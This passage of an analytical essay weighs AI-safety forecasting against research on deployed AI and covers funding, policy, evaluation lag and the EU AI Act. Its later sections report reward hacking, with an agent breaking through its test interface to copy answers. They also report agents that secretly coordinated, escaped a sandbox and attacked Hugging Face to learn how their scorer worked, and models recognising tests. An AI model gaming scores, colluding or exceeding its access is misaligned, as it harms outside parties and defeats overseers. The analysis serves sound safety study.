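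Nobody seems to have produced a comparable total for research on deployed systems, which would be hard to compile because the work is scattered across medicine, economics, law and computer science. Counts of conference papers are a rough substitute. Roytburg and Miller's collection has slightly more papers purely about ethics than purely about safety, so safety money has evidently not crowded ethics out of these conferences. But a count of papers can't show what each field would have produced with more money, and ethics is not the same as the study of deployed systems.

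The two kinds of work seem to rely mostly on different donors. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which pays founders to start AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so it would not fund a team that audits hiring software for bias. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and if it lost interest in AI safety, it would probably give the money to the others.

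Critics of work on future AI can also find money elsewhere. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, acknowledge support from an institute for media innovation, the US National Institutes of Health and a National Science Foundation programme on fairness in AI, none of which are on Manifund's list. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception to this separation between funders, because its plans cover AI's economic impact and effects on young people as well as model safety.

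Competition for people is more plausible. A programmer who can build tests for AI agents could also study how a company's staff use them, and some METR staff have done both. With so much money available for safety, such people may choose the topics that safety donors prefer. The staffing estimates don't show how many have made that choice.

A clearer loss may be within safety research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety researchers concentrate on what models could do and neglect how attackers actually use them. The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm, but it relies on news reports and so misses whatever journalists don't cover. Donors worried about catastrophe have good reason to pay for better records, since knowing how attackers use today's models would help them judge how future ones might be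 misused.

### Policies for a future that may not come

If superintelligence is coming, it seems sensible to limit how many organisations control it, because a government can monitor five companies more easily than five thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control. Examples are export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

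They argue that these restrictions would be hard to enforce and could make AI more dangerous. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher controls to achieve the same effect. With fewer companies competing, thousands of products might rely on one model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had counted on keeping AI scarce would also have few other defences if someone leaked or stole a model. Only employees of a few companies could study the best models closely, which would make it even harder for outside researchers to get access.

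Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and keep working. They sort resilience policies into four groups and think that people with very different expectations of AI could agree on three of them, which include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. Only the choice of whether to support the fourth group depends on what people expect of AI. That group includes encouraging competition and open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit might make a superintelligence harder to control.

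The main reply is that some safeguards take years to build, so governments must start before the danger is obvious. Nuclear nonproliferation, for example, took decades of diplomacy. Price noted in 2024 that the world did not yet have institutions to judge the most serious risks from AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They write that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. But they believe open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can give governments a few months at most, which they should use to build resilience. They also concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government's efforts so far have been "underwhelming".

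Building resilience to AI-enabled attacks also depends on capability forecasts, though mostly on short-range ones that people can check. Hospitals can't fix their computer security in a few months, and governments can't set up a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA that quickly either, so someone has to judge in advance which attacks AI will make easier.

The two sides also disagree about whether to base policy on probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no good basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

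Price answers this kind of objection by citing the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials either, but ignoring expert judgement was still a mistake. Price accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The engineers who warned about the shuttle's seals had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet designed the AI of 2030. His argument is a good reason to investigate and prepare, but a weaker reason to ban anything.

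Encryption is a better example for the critics. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed to guarantee itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Governments can overreact to a new technology, but they can't tell from this example whether they are overreacting to AI.

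So far, the downsides of restricting AI are mostly predicted. Kapoor and Narayanan call US export controls on chips "a modest intervention". Amodei's November proposal, which would let the government block a model before it is trained, would go much further. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting companies because of what criminals might do with their products, but this objection applies less well to the proposal, because in the Hugging Face attack a company's own agents did the damage.

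People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about the future. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that an abnormally powerful technology makes it even more important not to slow down a country's own defences.

### Missed dates and the goal of AGI

If someone warns that AI will be dangerous by a certain year and nothing happens, people may ignore the next warning. No study seems to have measured how large this effect is. The nearest evidence comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They found this strange, since a single product is weak evidence about AI's long-term course.

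In 2026, people still listened to forecasters who had gotten dates wrong. Amodei's rivals supported his call for a slowdown even though his prediction about AI-written code had failed a year earlier. Perhaps they had forgotten the prediction, or the attack on Hugging Face mattered more to them.

Price would tolerate some false alarms. Emergency departments examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. But emergency departments see new patients every day, while the public hears the same few people warn about AI year after year and may stop believing them after repeated false alarms. Forecasters can limit this damage by giving probabilities, but only if journalists report the percentage along with the predicted date.

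Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned about how the goal of AGI affects research. They object to making it the field's single "north-star goal" and describe six "traps" that this makes worse. One is the illusion that everyone means the same thing by AGI. For example, OpenAI's public definition doesn't mention profits, but according to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

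A vague goal also encourages bad science. If nobody has specified what would count as AGI, researchers can present almost any good result as progress and need not treat any result as failure. Developers can also build up "generality debt" by using a system's flexibility as an excuse to postpone deciding what it is for, a decision that takes more effort later. A system meant to do everything is hard to test because it has no standard operating conditions.

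The other three traps concern how the field chooses its goals. Researchers may treat a choice that involves moral and political values as purely technical, or adopt a goal because of luck or money rather than merit. They may also exclude other disciplines and the people AI will affect. Few universities can afford the computing power that work on AGI requires, which leaves a handful of companies in charge of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, involve more people in choosing them, and share computing power more evenly.

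Some researchers have proposed defining levels of AGI, modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would work, though they can't rule it out. In their view, many people like AGI because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition would not control its use.

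Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show convincingly that people disagree about what AGI means, but they don't show how much harm the disagreement does. They cite poor practices from across machine learning without comparing research aimed at AGI with similar research that has a narrower goal. Their criticism also applies more to AI companies than to the more careful forecasters. Kokotajlo's group, for example, forecasts specific milestones such as the Automated Coder, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

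Hattiangadi and colleagues think the larger threat is the "hyperscaling" that companies undertake in the race to AGI. They write that AI's energy demand may reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, and that fossil fuels are expected to supply most of the increase. They also cite a UN report that global warming could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. They see little reason to think AGI would arrive in time to solve the climate crisis, even if it could.

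Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the emissions would do damage whether or not anyone achieves AGI. But data centres also run the chatbots and programming tools that people use today, so only part of the 3% is due to the pursuit of AGI, and they don't estimate how much. Their case for dismissing the danger from AI is weaker. They argue that any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe must be tiny because nobody knows how to build AGI, but that is a reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, not to be nearly certain that it won't. People who fear AGI and people who fear the emissions could both support building data centres more slowly.

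### Which costs have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the opportunity cost, because the sums are large and critics can name research that safety donors neglect. But research on deployed systems has probably lost much less than those sums, since few of these donors would have funded it. The evidence for damage to credibility and research goals is second strongest, almost entirely because confusion about AGI is documented. There is hardly any evidence that missed forecast dates have made people ignore later warnings.

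Restrictive policies rank third because the case against them depends on analogies with older technologies and on measures that governments have mostly not taken. They could still become the largest of the four problems if governments begin licensing models. Distraction ranks last because researchers have tested its effect on public opinion directly and found that concern about present harms persisted. A good study of what legislators and regulators neglect could change that ranking.

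## What does a focus on deployed models cost?

Studies of deployed models take time to run and publish, and developers release new models in the meantime. Much of the published evidence is therefore about outdated models. This matters little to someone who wants to know about one particular model, but many readers want to know what AI can do now. Governments may also write laws around the older systems they have evidence about.

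### Out of date on publication day

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the LLMs tested in published research lag behind the best models. They searched a database for research papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and got 112,303 results. They kept 18,574 papers that tested a named LLM on a practical task, often in medicine, law, education or programming. A language model sorted the papers, and two people checked a sample of its work.

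Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale. They subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested in each paper from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap grew by about four points with each year of publication.

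The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on a guess about when models were tested. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave the test date. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be scored, it was 3.52 points.

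Since 3.52 is close to 3.83, many researchers may be choosing fairly good models and then taking about a year to publish. But papers that give a test date may not be typical. In medicine, 28% of papers give one, compared with 5% in programming, and teams that record the date may also choose their models more carefully.

For someone reading a new paper, the uncertainty about test dates matters less than it seems. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place on the day of publication, the median gap was 14.84 points. That is roughly how far the tested models were behind the best public model when the papers came out, regardless of when the tests took place.

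ECI points are easier to understand when converted to months of progress. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, compared with about 12.5 a year in the trend Gringras and Salahshoor calculated for March 2023 to April 2026.

| Gap | ECI points | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 12.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At testing, with most dates assumed | 10.45 | 8 | 10 |
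| At testing, in papers that state the date | 3.52 | 3 | 3 |
| At publication (approximate) | 14.84 | 12 | 14 |

The gap in months measures how far a model's capability trails the best available, not its age. A team that tested GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in the week of its release would still have a gap of several months. The best score also rises in jumps, so a gain of the same number of points can take a few weeks or most of a year. Because the ECI combines many benchmarks, a 10-point lead might come mostly from mathematics and make little difference to a patient asking about a headache.

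Unclear model names add to the uncertainty. Many researchers wrote only that they had tested "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor counted this as GPT-3.5. When they instead accounted for which model ChatGPT was running at the time, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

### From one model to "AI"

An old result does little harm if readers know which model it is about. However, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so have risen by 23% a year.

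Abstracts also leave out how researchers set up the model. Some models can work through a problem step by step before answering, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Among papers that tested such a model, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on, and 21.2% stated it in the full text. A doctor might read that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" without learning that the researchers had tested GPT-4o mini with no reasoning and no web search.

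Small disadvantages in the setup can compound. If nine settings each preserved 95% of a model's performance and acted independently, together they would preserve only 63% (0.95⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor use this as an illustration and acknowledge that real settings interact, so a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another.

They propose a reporting checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of AI the conclusion is meant to cover, and whether reasoning was turned on. In most papers this would take about two sentences. The checklist would prevent some misunderstandings but wouldn't make the results any newer, so they also suggest that funders pay for access to the best models, since academics without that money may test whatever is free.

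### Medical trials of discontinued models

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the age of the models studied instead of their capability. They collected 11,628 records on LLMs in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that named a model whose release they could date, they calculated the evaluation lag, the time from the newest named model's release to the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of the period to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) at the end.

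The mean lag would have risen even if researchers had never changed what they studied, because a family of models gets one quarter older every quarter once its developer stops updating it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the lag would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. It actually rose by 0.329, so researchers' moves to newer models offset about 56% of the increase (1 − 0.329/0.753).

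Randomised trials, which usually provide the best evidence about treatment, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial appeared seven quarters after its model's release, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Only 84 of the 11,628 records were trials. The shortage was worst for some of the newest uses, such as medical AI agents, where only seven of 678 records were randomised, controlled or prospective studies.

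Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials mostly to the choice of model, rather than to how long trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, meaning one with no new release since the start of 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials lagged no further behind than other studies. They reason that if slowness were the main cause, these trials would have been further behind too.

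This argument is weaker than it looks. Only 22 trials tested a current family, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues point out. More seriously, they date each family by its latest release before the study was published. Suppose a team tested a model in January 2024, the developer updated the family in December 2025, and the team published a month later. The recorded lag would be one quarter, although the model tested was at least two years old. This method makes the lag look small for current families however long a trial takes.

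A trial can also end up in the discontinued group because the research was slow. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was widely used, and published in 2025 would count as testing a discontinued family. In the UK medical trial described earlier, GPT-4o was a few months old when participants used it, but the results came out 16 months after testing ended. The choice of model and the slowness of the research probably both matter, but their effects are hard to separate with these data.

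Their advice is useful in either case. Researchers could name the newest model when they register a trial and allow for updates, or design the trial so that the model can be replaced. For example, a hospital could test a system that checks doctors' notes and upgrade its model halfway through. The result would apply to the checking system, which the hospital might use for years, but it would be harder to tell how much each model had contributed.

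Bin Tareaf and colleagues also report that only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified its version, and conclude that nobody can tell which system the other trials tested. That conclusion is too strong, because they searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial's methods section may give the version.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these gaps would be larger if the comparison included unreleased models. Gringras and Salahshoor define the frontier as the best model available to the public, so a team that tests it on release day has a gap of zero. But the company may have been using that model for months and may already have a better one. If a company held a model back for four months while capabilities rose by 15 ECI points a year, outsiders would be another five points behind.

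In METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the best evidence that progress had sped up came from unreleased models, so even careful testing of released models couldn't have settled the question.

The gap between public and internal models doesn't matter for a study of patients or pupils, who can't use unreleased models, but it does when people treat studies of public models as evidence about the most capable AI in existence. Some effects of an internal model, such as faster AI research or an attack by a company's own AI agents, can occur before any outside researcher has tried the model.

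### When an older model is the right one to study

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that findings about older models don't become less true as the frontier advances. A correct finding about GPT-4o, for example, remains correct about GPT-4o after OpenAI releases a better model. But they didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

They checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, as would be expected if old models were the main reason for disappointing results. They found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, well within what chance could produce. However, the labels for positive and negative conclusions were imperfect, and a newer model might still have changed the results of many individual studies.

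Another reply is that many people don't use the best model. A school may only be able to afford a cheap one, and a hospital may keep the version it has already approved. Researchers studying AI's effects on these people should test the models they use, even if those are ten points behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to compare each paper with the best model that cost no more than ten times as much as the cheapest basic one, but they lacked the past prices to do so. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 10.45-point gap comes from researchers sensibly studying affordable models.

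This defence works better for a cheap current model than for GPT-3.5. By Gringras and Salahshoor's count, the best model tested in 810 of 8,775 papers in 2025 was GPT-3.5 or older. Some of those researchers may have been studying products that still ran on such models, but most probably were not. Anyone who defends an old model as typical of real use should show that people still use it.

Research on deployed systems can also produce findings about people and organisations, such as the shortage of human reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied. That shortage depends on how the company organises its work, so a better model won't necessarily make the finding obsolete. The ECI gap is therefore a poor guide to the value of this kind of research.

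### The EU AI Act's late additions

Lawmakers can fall behind in a similar way. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act adapted its system for checking products from EU product safety law, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Madiega's briefing for the European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), describes the proposal as focused on specific uses of AI and their risks. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face stricter rules than a spam filter.

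That approach suits software built for one purpose, but it is awkward for a language model that customers can build into a hiring tool or a homework app, because the developer may not know how customers will use the model. The 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" only once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023).

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. But some officials had noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. The forum post *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* welcomed an early amendment by the Council, which represents the member states, as the first time regulation of general AI had been "on the table". In May 2022 the member states discussed a French text that defined general-purpose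 systems (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*).

*The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the Council adopted its official position, with a new section on general-purpose AI, on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so it can't have been the reason for that section. ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament. Parliament's political groups agreed in April 2023 that systems such as ChatGPT should meet additional requirements before going on sale, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. Parliament then added duties for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes.

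The two institutions reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. General-purpose AI now had its own rules alongside the original ones, which *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a "parallel governance track". Under the Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. That number will need revising as AI advances, unlike the comparison with the most advanced models, which adjusts automatically. The rules lawmakers added late also took effect before most of the rules for high-risk uses, according to the European Commission.

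The EU therefore had to rewrite its narrow first draft in a hurry, which made the law more complicated. If the Act had passed in its original form in 2022, it would have had few rules designed for the most widely discussed AI product in the world. But researchers who studied deployed systems were not clearly to blame. The Commission was following its usual approach to product safety, and people still need protection from unfair hiring software whatever model it runs on.

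### How much evidence should come first?

A government that waits for proof of harm can also fall behind. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe risks from advanced AI, and wrote that any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". That year the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

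*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to detect. Nobody can collect evidence of an unprecedented accident until it happens.

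The delays described above make this problem worse. If a study comes out about a year behind the best public models and a law takes more than two years to negotiate, as the AI Act did, the law will rest on evidence about AI that is at least three years old. That may be acceptable for biased lending, where a late law still protects future borrowers, but it is much less acceptable for irreversible harm.

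Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from "process" regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

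They propose 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. Another is a register of frontier systems that includes models companies never release, so governments would know about some of the models outsiders can't test. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures. The UK and the US had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

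Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research into smoking. The comparison shows how an industry can misuse uncertainty, but it doesn't show that anyone is doing so with AI. Scientists had already documented serious harm from smoking by the 1960s, while the mass-casualty risks that SB 1047 addressed were still mostly predictions. They make a stronger point when they complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose the company ties of five of the 17 people who wrote it, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

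The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2025 Bommasani, his original co-authors and three others acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and disclosed several of the group's roles at companies. They recommended measures much like those of Casper and colleagues, such as testing before release, more public disclosure and monitoring of harm after release. They also called for legal protection for outside researchers who test a model's safeguards by trying to get around them, which many companies' terms of service forbid.

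They still put more weight on "marginal risk", the extra danger AI adds to existing technology such as search engines. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, compared a group given the internet with a group given the internet plus LLMs. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for dangers that already existed. But a trial can measure only the marginal risk of the models it uses, and Casper and colleagues point out that estimates for future models will always be partly speculative. A government that insists on measured marginal risk before restricting a model will usually have to wait until people have been using the model for some time.

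Casper and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the burden of their own proposals. They call the downside of registering a few extra systems "practically negligible", which is fair because a registration form takes only an afternoon to complete. Independent assessments and regular monitoring reports take much more work, and a government needs enough technical staff to understand them. Without those staff, regulators could collect hundreds of reports and still fail to notice a dangerous model.

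## Do findings about today's models hold for later ones?

Much of the dispute between forecasters and researchers of deployed systems depends on how long findings last. If what researchers learn from today's chatbots also holds for their successors, studying present systems helps prepare for later ones, and the two groups have less to argue about. Otherwise, a good study may be useless within a year to anyone worried about future systems. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) thinks that some research on making current systems safer may provide a foundation for later ones, and that institutions created to govern AI now may persist for decades.

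### Which findings last?

Findings about what a model cannot do go out of date fastest, and delays in evaluation make the problem worse. On METR's tests, GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was less than two and a half hours, and three months later Claude Opus 4.5's was almost five. Anyone who concluded in August that AI would usually fail at a four-hour programming task had to revise that conclusion before the end of the year.

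Findings about how a training method goes wrong can hold for later models as long as developers keep using the method. About a decade ago, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. In 2026 OpenAI cited that program as an early case of the behaviour behind its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Language models have little in common with the program, but developers still train them by rewarding high scores.

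Findings about how people and institutions respond to AI may last longest, because the people remain when a new model is released. For example, METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down and that they overestimated how much it helped. The slowdown had probably disappeared by early 2026. The finding about overestimation held up better, since METR was confident that two respondents to its survey that spring had exaggerated their gains.

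Two people are weak evidence, and people can learn. An organisation that reads about its own mistake may correct it within weeks, but institutions can also be very slow to change. Baum mentions a 2016 report that some US nuclear weapon systems still used 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s.

### Reward hacking, from forecast to observation

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed it among five research problems that could lead to accidents with real-world AI. They traced it to a wrong "objective function", the formula that determines a system's score. They expected such problems to become "increasingly important" as AI became more capable (quoted in a 2017 blog summary, also titled *Concrete problems in AI safety*).

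The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score something easier to check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. If a model solves a programming task honestly in 5 of 100 attempts and fools the tests in another 10, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are cheats, and training strengthens cheating more than programming. If the task is impossible, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. A more capable model won't necessarily cheat less, because a better programmer is also better at fooling tests.

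By 2025 researchers could study real examples instead of toy ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "metagaming" in o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Metagaming means reasoning explicitly about how the training or test works in order to score higher. It emerged in o3 from training intended only to improve the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the reward hacks the company sees are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but the hacks have become more complex as models have improved. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, broke through its testing interface to reach the original and copied it into its answer. Its written reasoning shows it first considered whether this was allowed.

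The 2016 forecast has held up well, though it was modest. It described a type of failure and predicted that the problem would grow, but it gave no date or rate, so nobody could score it the way people score a timeline. It held up because there is still a gap between what developers want and what they can measure, even though they now build a completely different kind of AI.

Researchers once had to argue that reward hacking would occur, but they can now count instances of it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It found that as training went on, the model tried more often to search for hidden files or evaluation code and to probe the limits of its tools. People who study existing systems can therefore now study reward hacking, though some of the most revealing cases come from models that outsiders can't use.

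### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the break-in, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a staff member from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

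The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, which escalated on 11 July. They gained control of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Some agents refused to take part, and a few wrote that the attack was unethical. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed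 it.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Findings that models can't do something usually go out of date quickly, but not if the task really has no solution. No future model will solve such a task, though a more capable one may go to greater lengths to appear to have solved it.

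In late July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not even have considered this cheating. But METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that they already had a shortcut to the flags and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag.

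OpenAI attributed the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, agents adopting goals from one another, and missing safeguards. It still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, so it gives ordinary cheating more weight than METR does. In a test OpenAI later built, attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. So a finding about one use of a model may not hold for another use of the same model.

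METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. The team caught several errors in the model's analysis and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's explanation of that.

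In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They had the known weaknesses fixed and allowed testing to resume, and within days the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

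This was a failure of communication, so a better model would not have fixed it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for raising the alarm. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is not yet clear whether they will pause when that would delay an expensive training run.

### Models that recognise tests

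Findings about today's models may not hold for later ones, partly because later models may be better at recognising tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it does with real users. Li and colleagues note that it might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it takes the situation for a simulation in which nothing matters.

To measure this ability, Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. Each model answered up to five two-choice questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test. A transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

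The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Scores rose from the oldest to the newest model tested, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Part of Anthropic's rise may be due to model size rather than age, because the lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's small model.

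These figures show how well models can recognize tests when asked, but models may not consider whether they are being tested unprompted, or act on it. In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers wrongly called these sessions tests.

False alarms, in which a model mistakes real use for a test, matter. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in real use. If it recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes half of real use for tests, it will misbehave in 20% of tests and 50% of real use. Testers would underestimate the problem, but they would still see it. If a later model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes only 1% of real use for tests, it will misbehave in 1% of tests and 99% of real use. Testers could easily miss the misbehaviour or dismiss it as a fluke.

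Models' ability to recognize tests has already disrupted some evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. In all six models the paper examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

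The Hugging Face attack complicates the usual worry that models will behave well only during tests. The agents recognized that they were in an evaluation and spent days reasoning about its scorer. Recognizing the evaluation gave them a reason to attack rather than restraining them.

### Is progress continuous enough to learn from?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) claims that models' ability to recognize tests grows predictably with their size. The study examined the internal activity of models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The difference between test and ordinary prompts was clearer in larger models, roughly following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the effect by the same factor. If this is right, researchers can use small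 models to forecast this trend, which threatens to make tests misleading.

"Predictably" is too strong, though. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis, and its larger models did not show the expected increase. They suspected that Qwen models had already seen some of the test material, but leaving out a family that doesn't fit makes any trend look neater. They also used the best result from any layer of each model, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they have more layers. They write that the trend allows researchers to forecast "deceptive behavior", but they measured only whether models could tell the prompts apart.

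Safeguards present a harder problem, because they may work well only until models reach some level of ability. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which its agents ran, but the agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. The earlier finding that the environment was secure depended on what models could not yet do, so it stopped holding once they could exploit those flaws.

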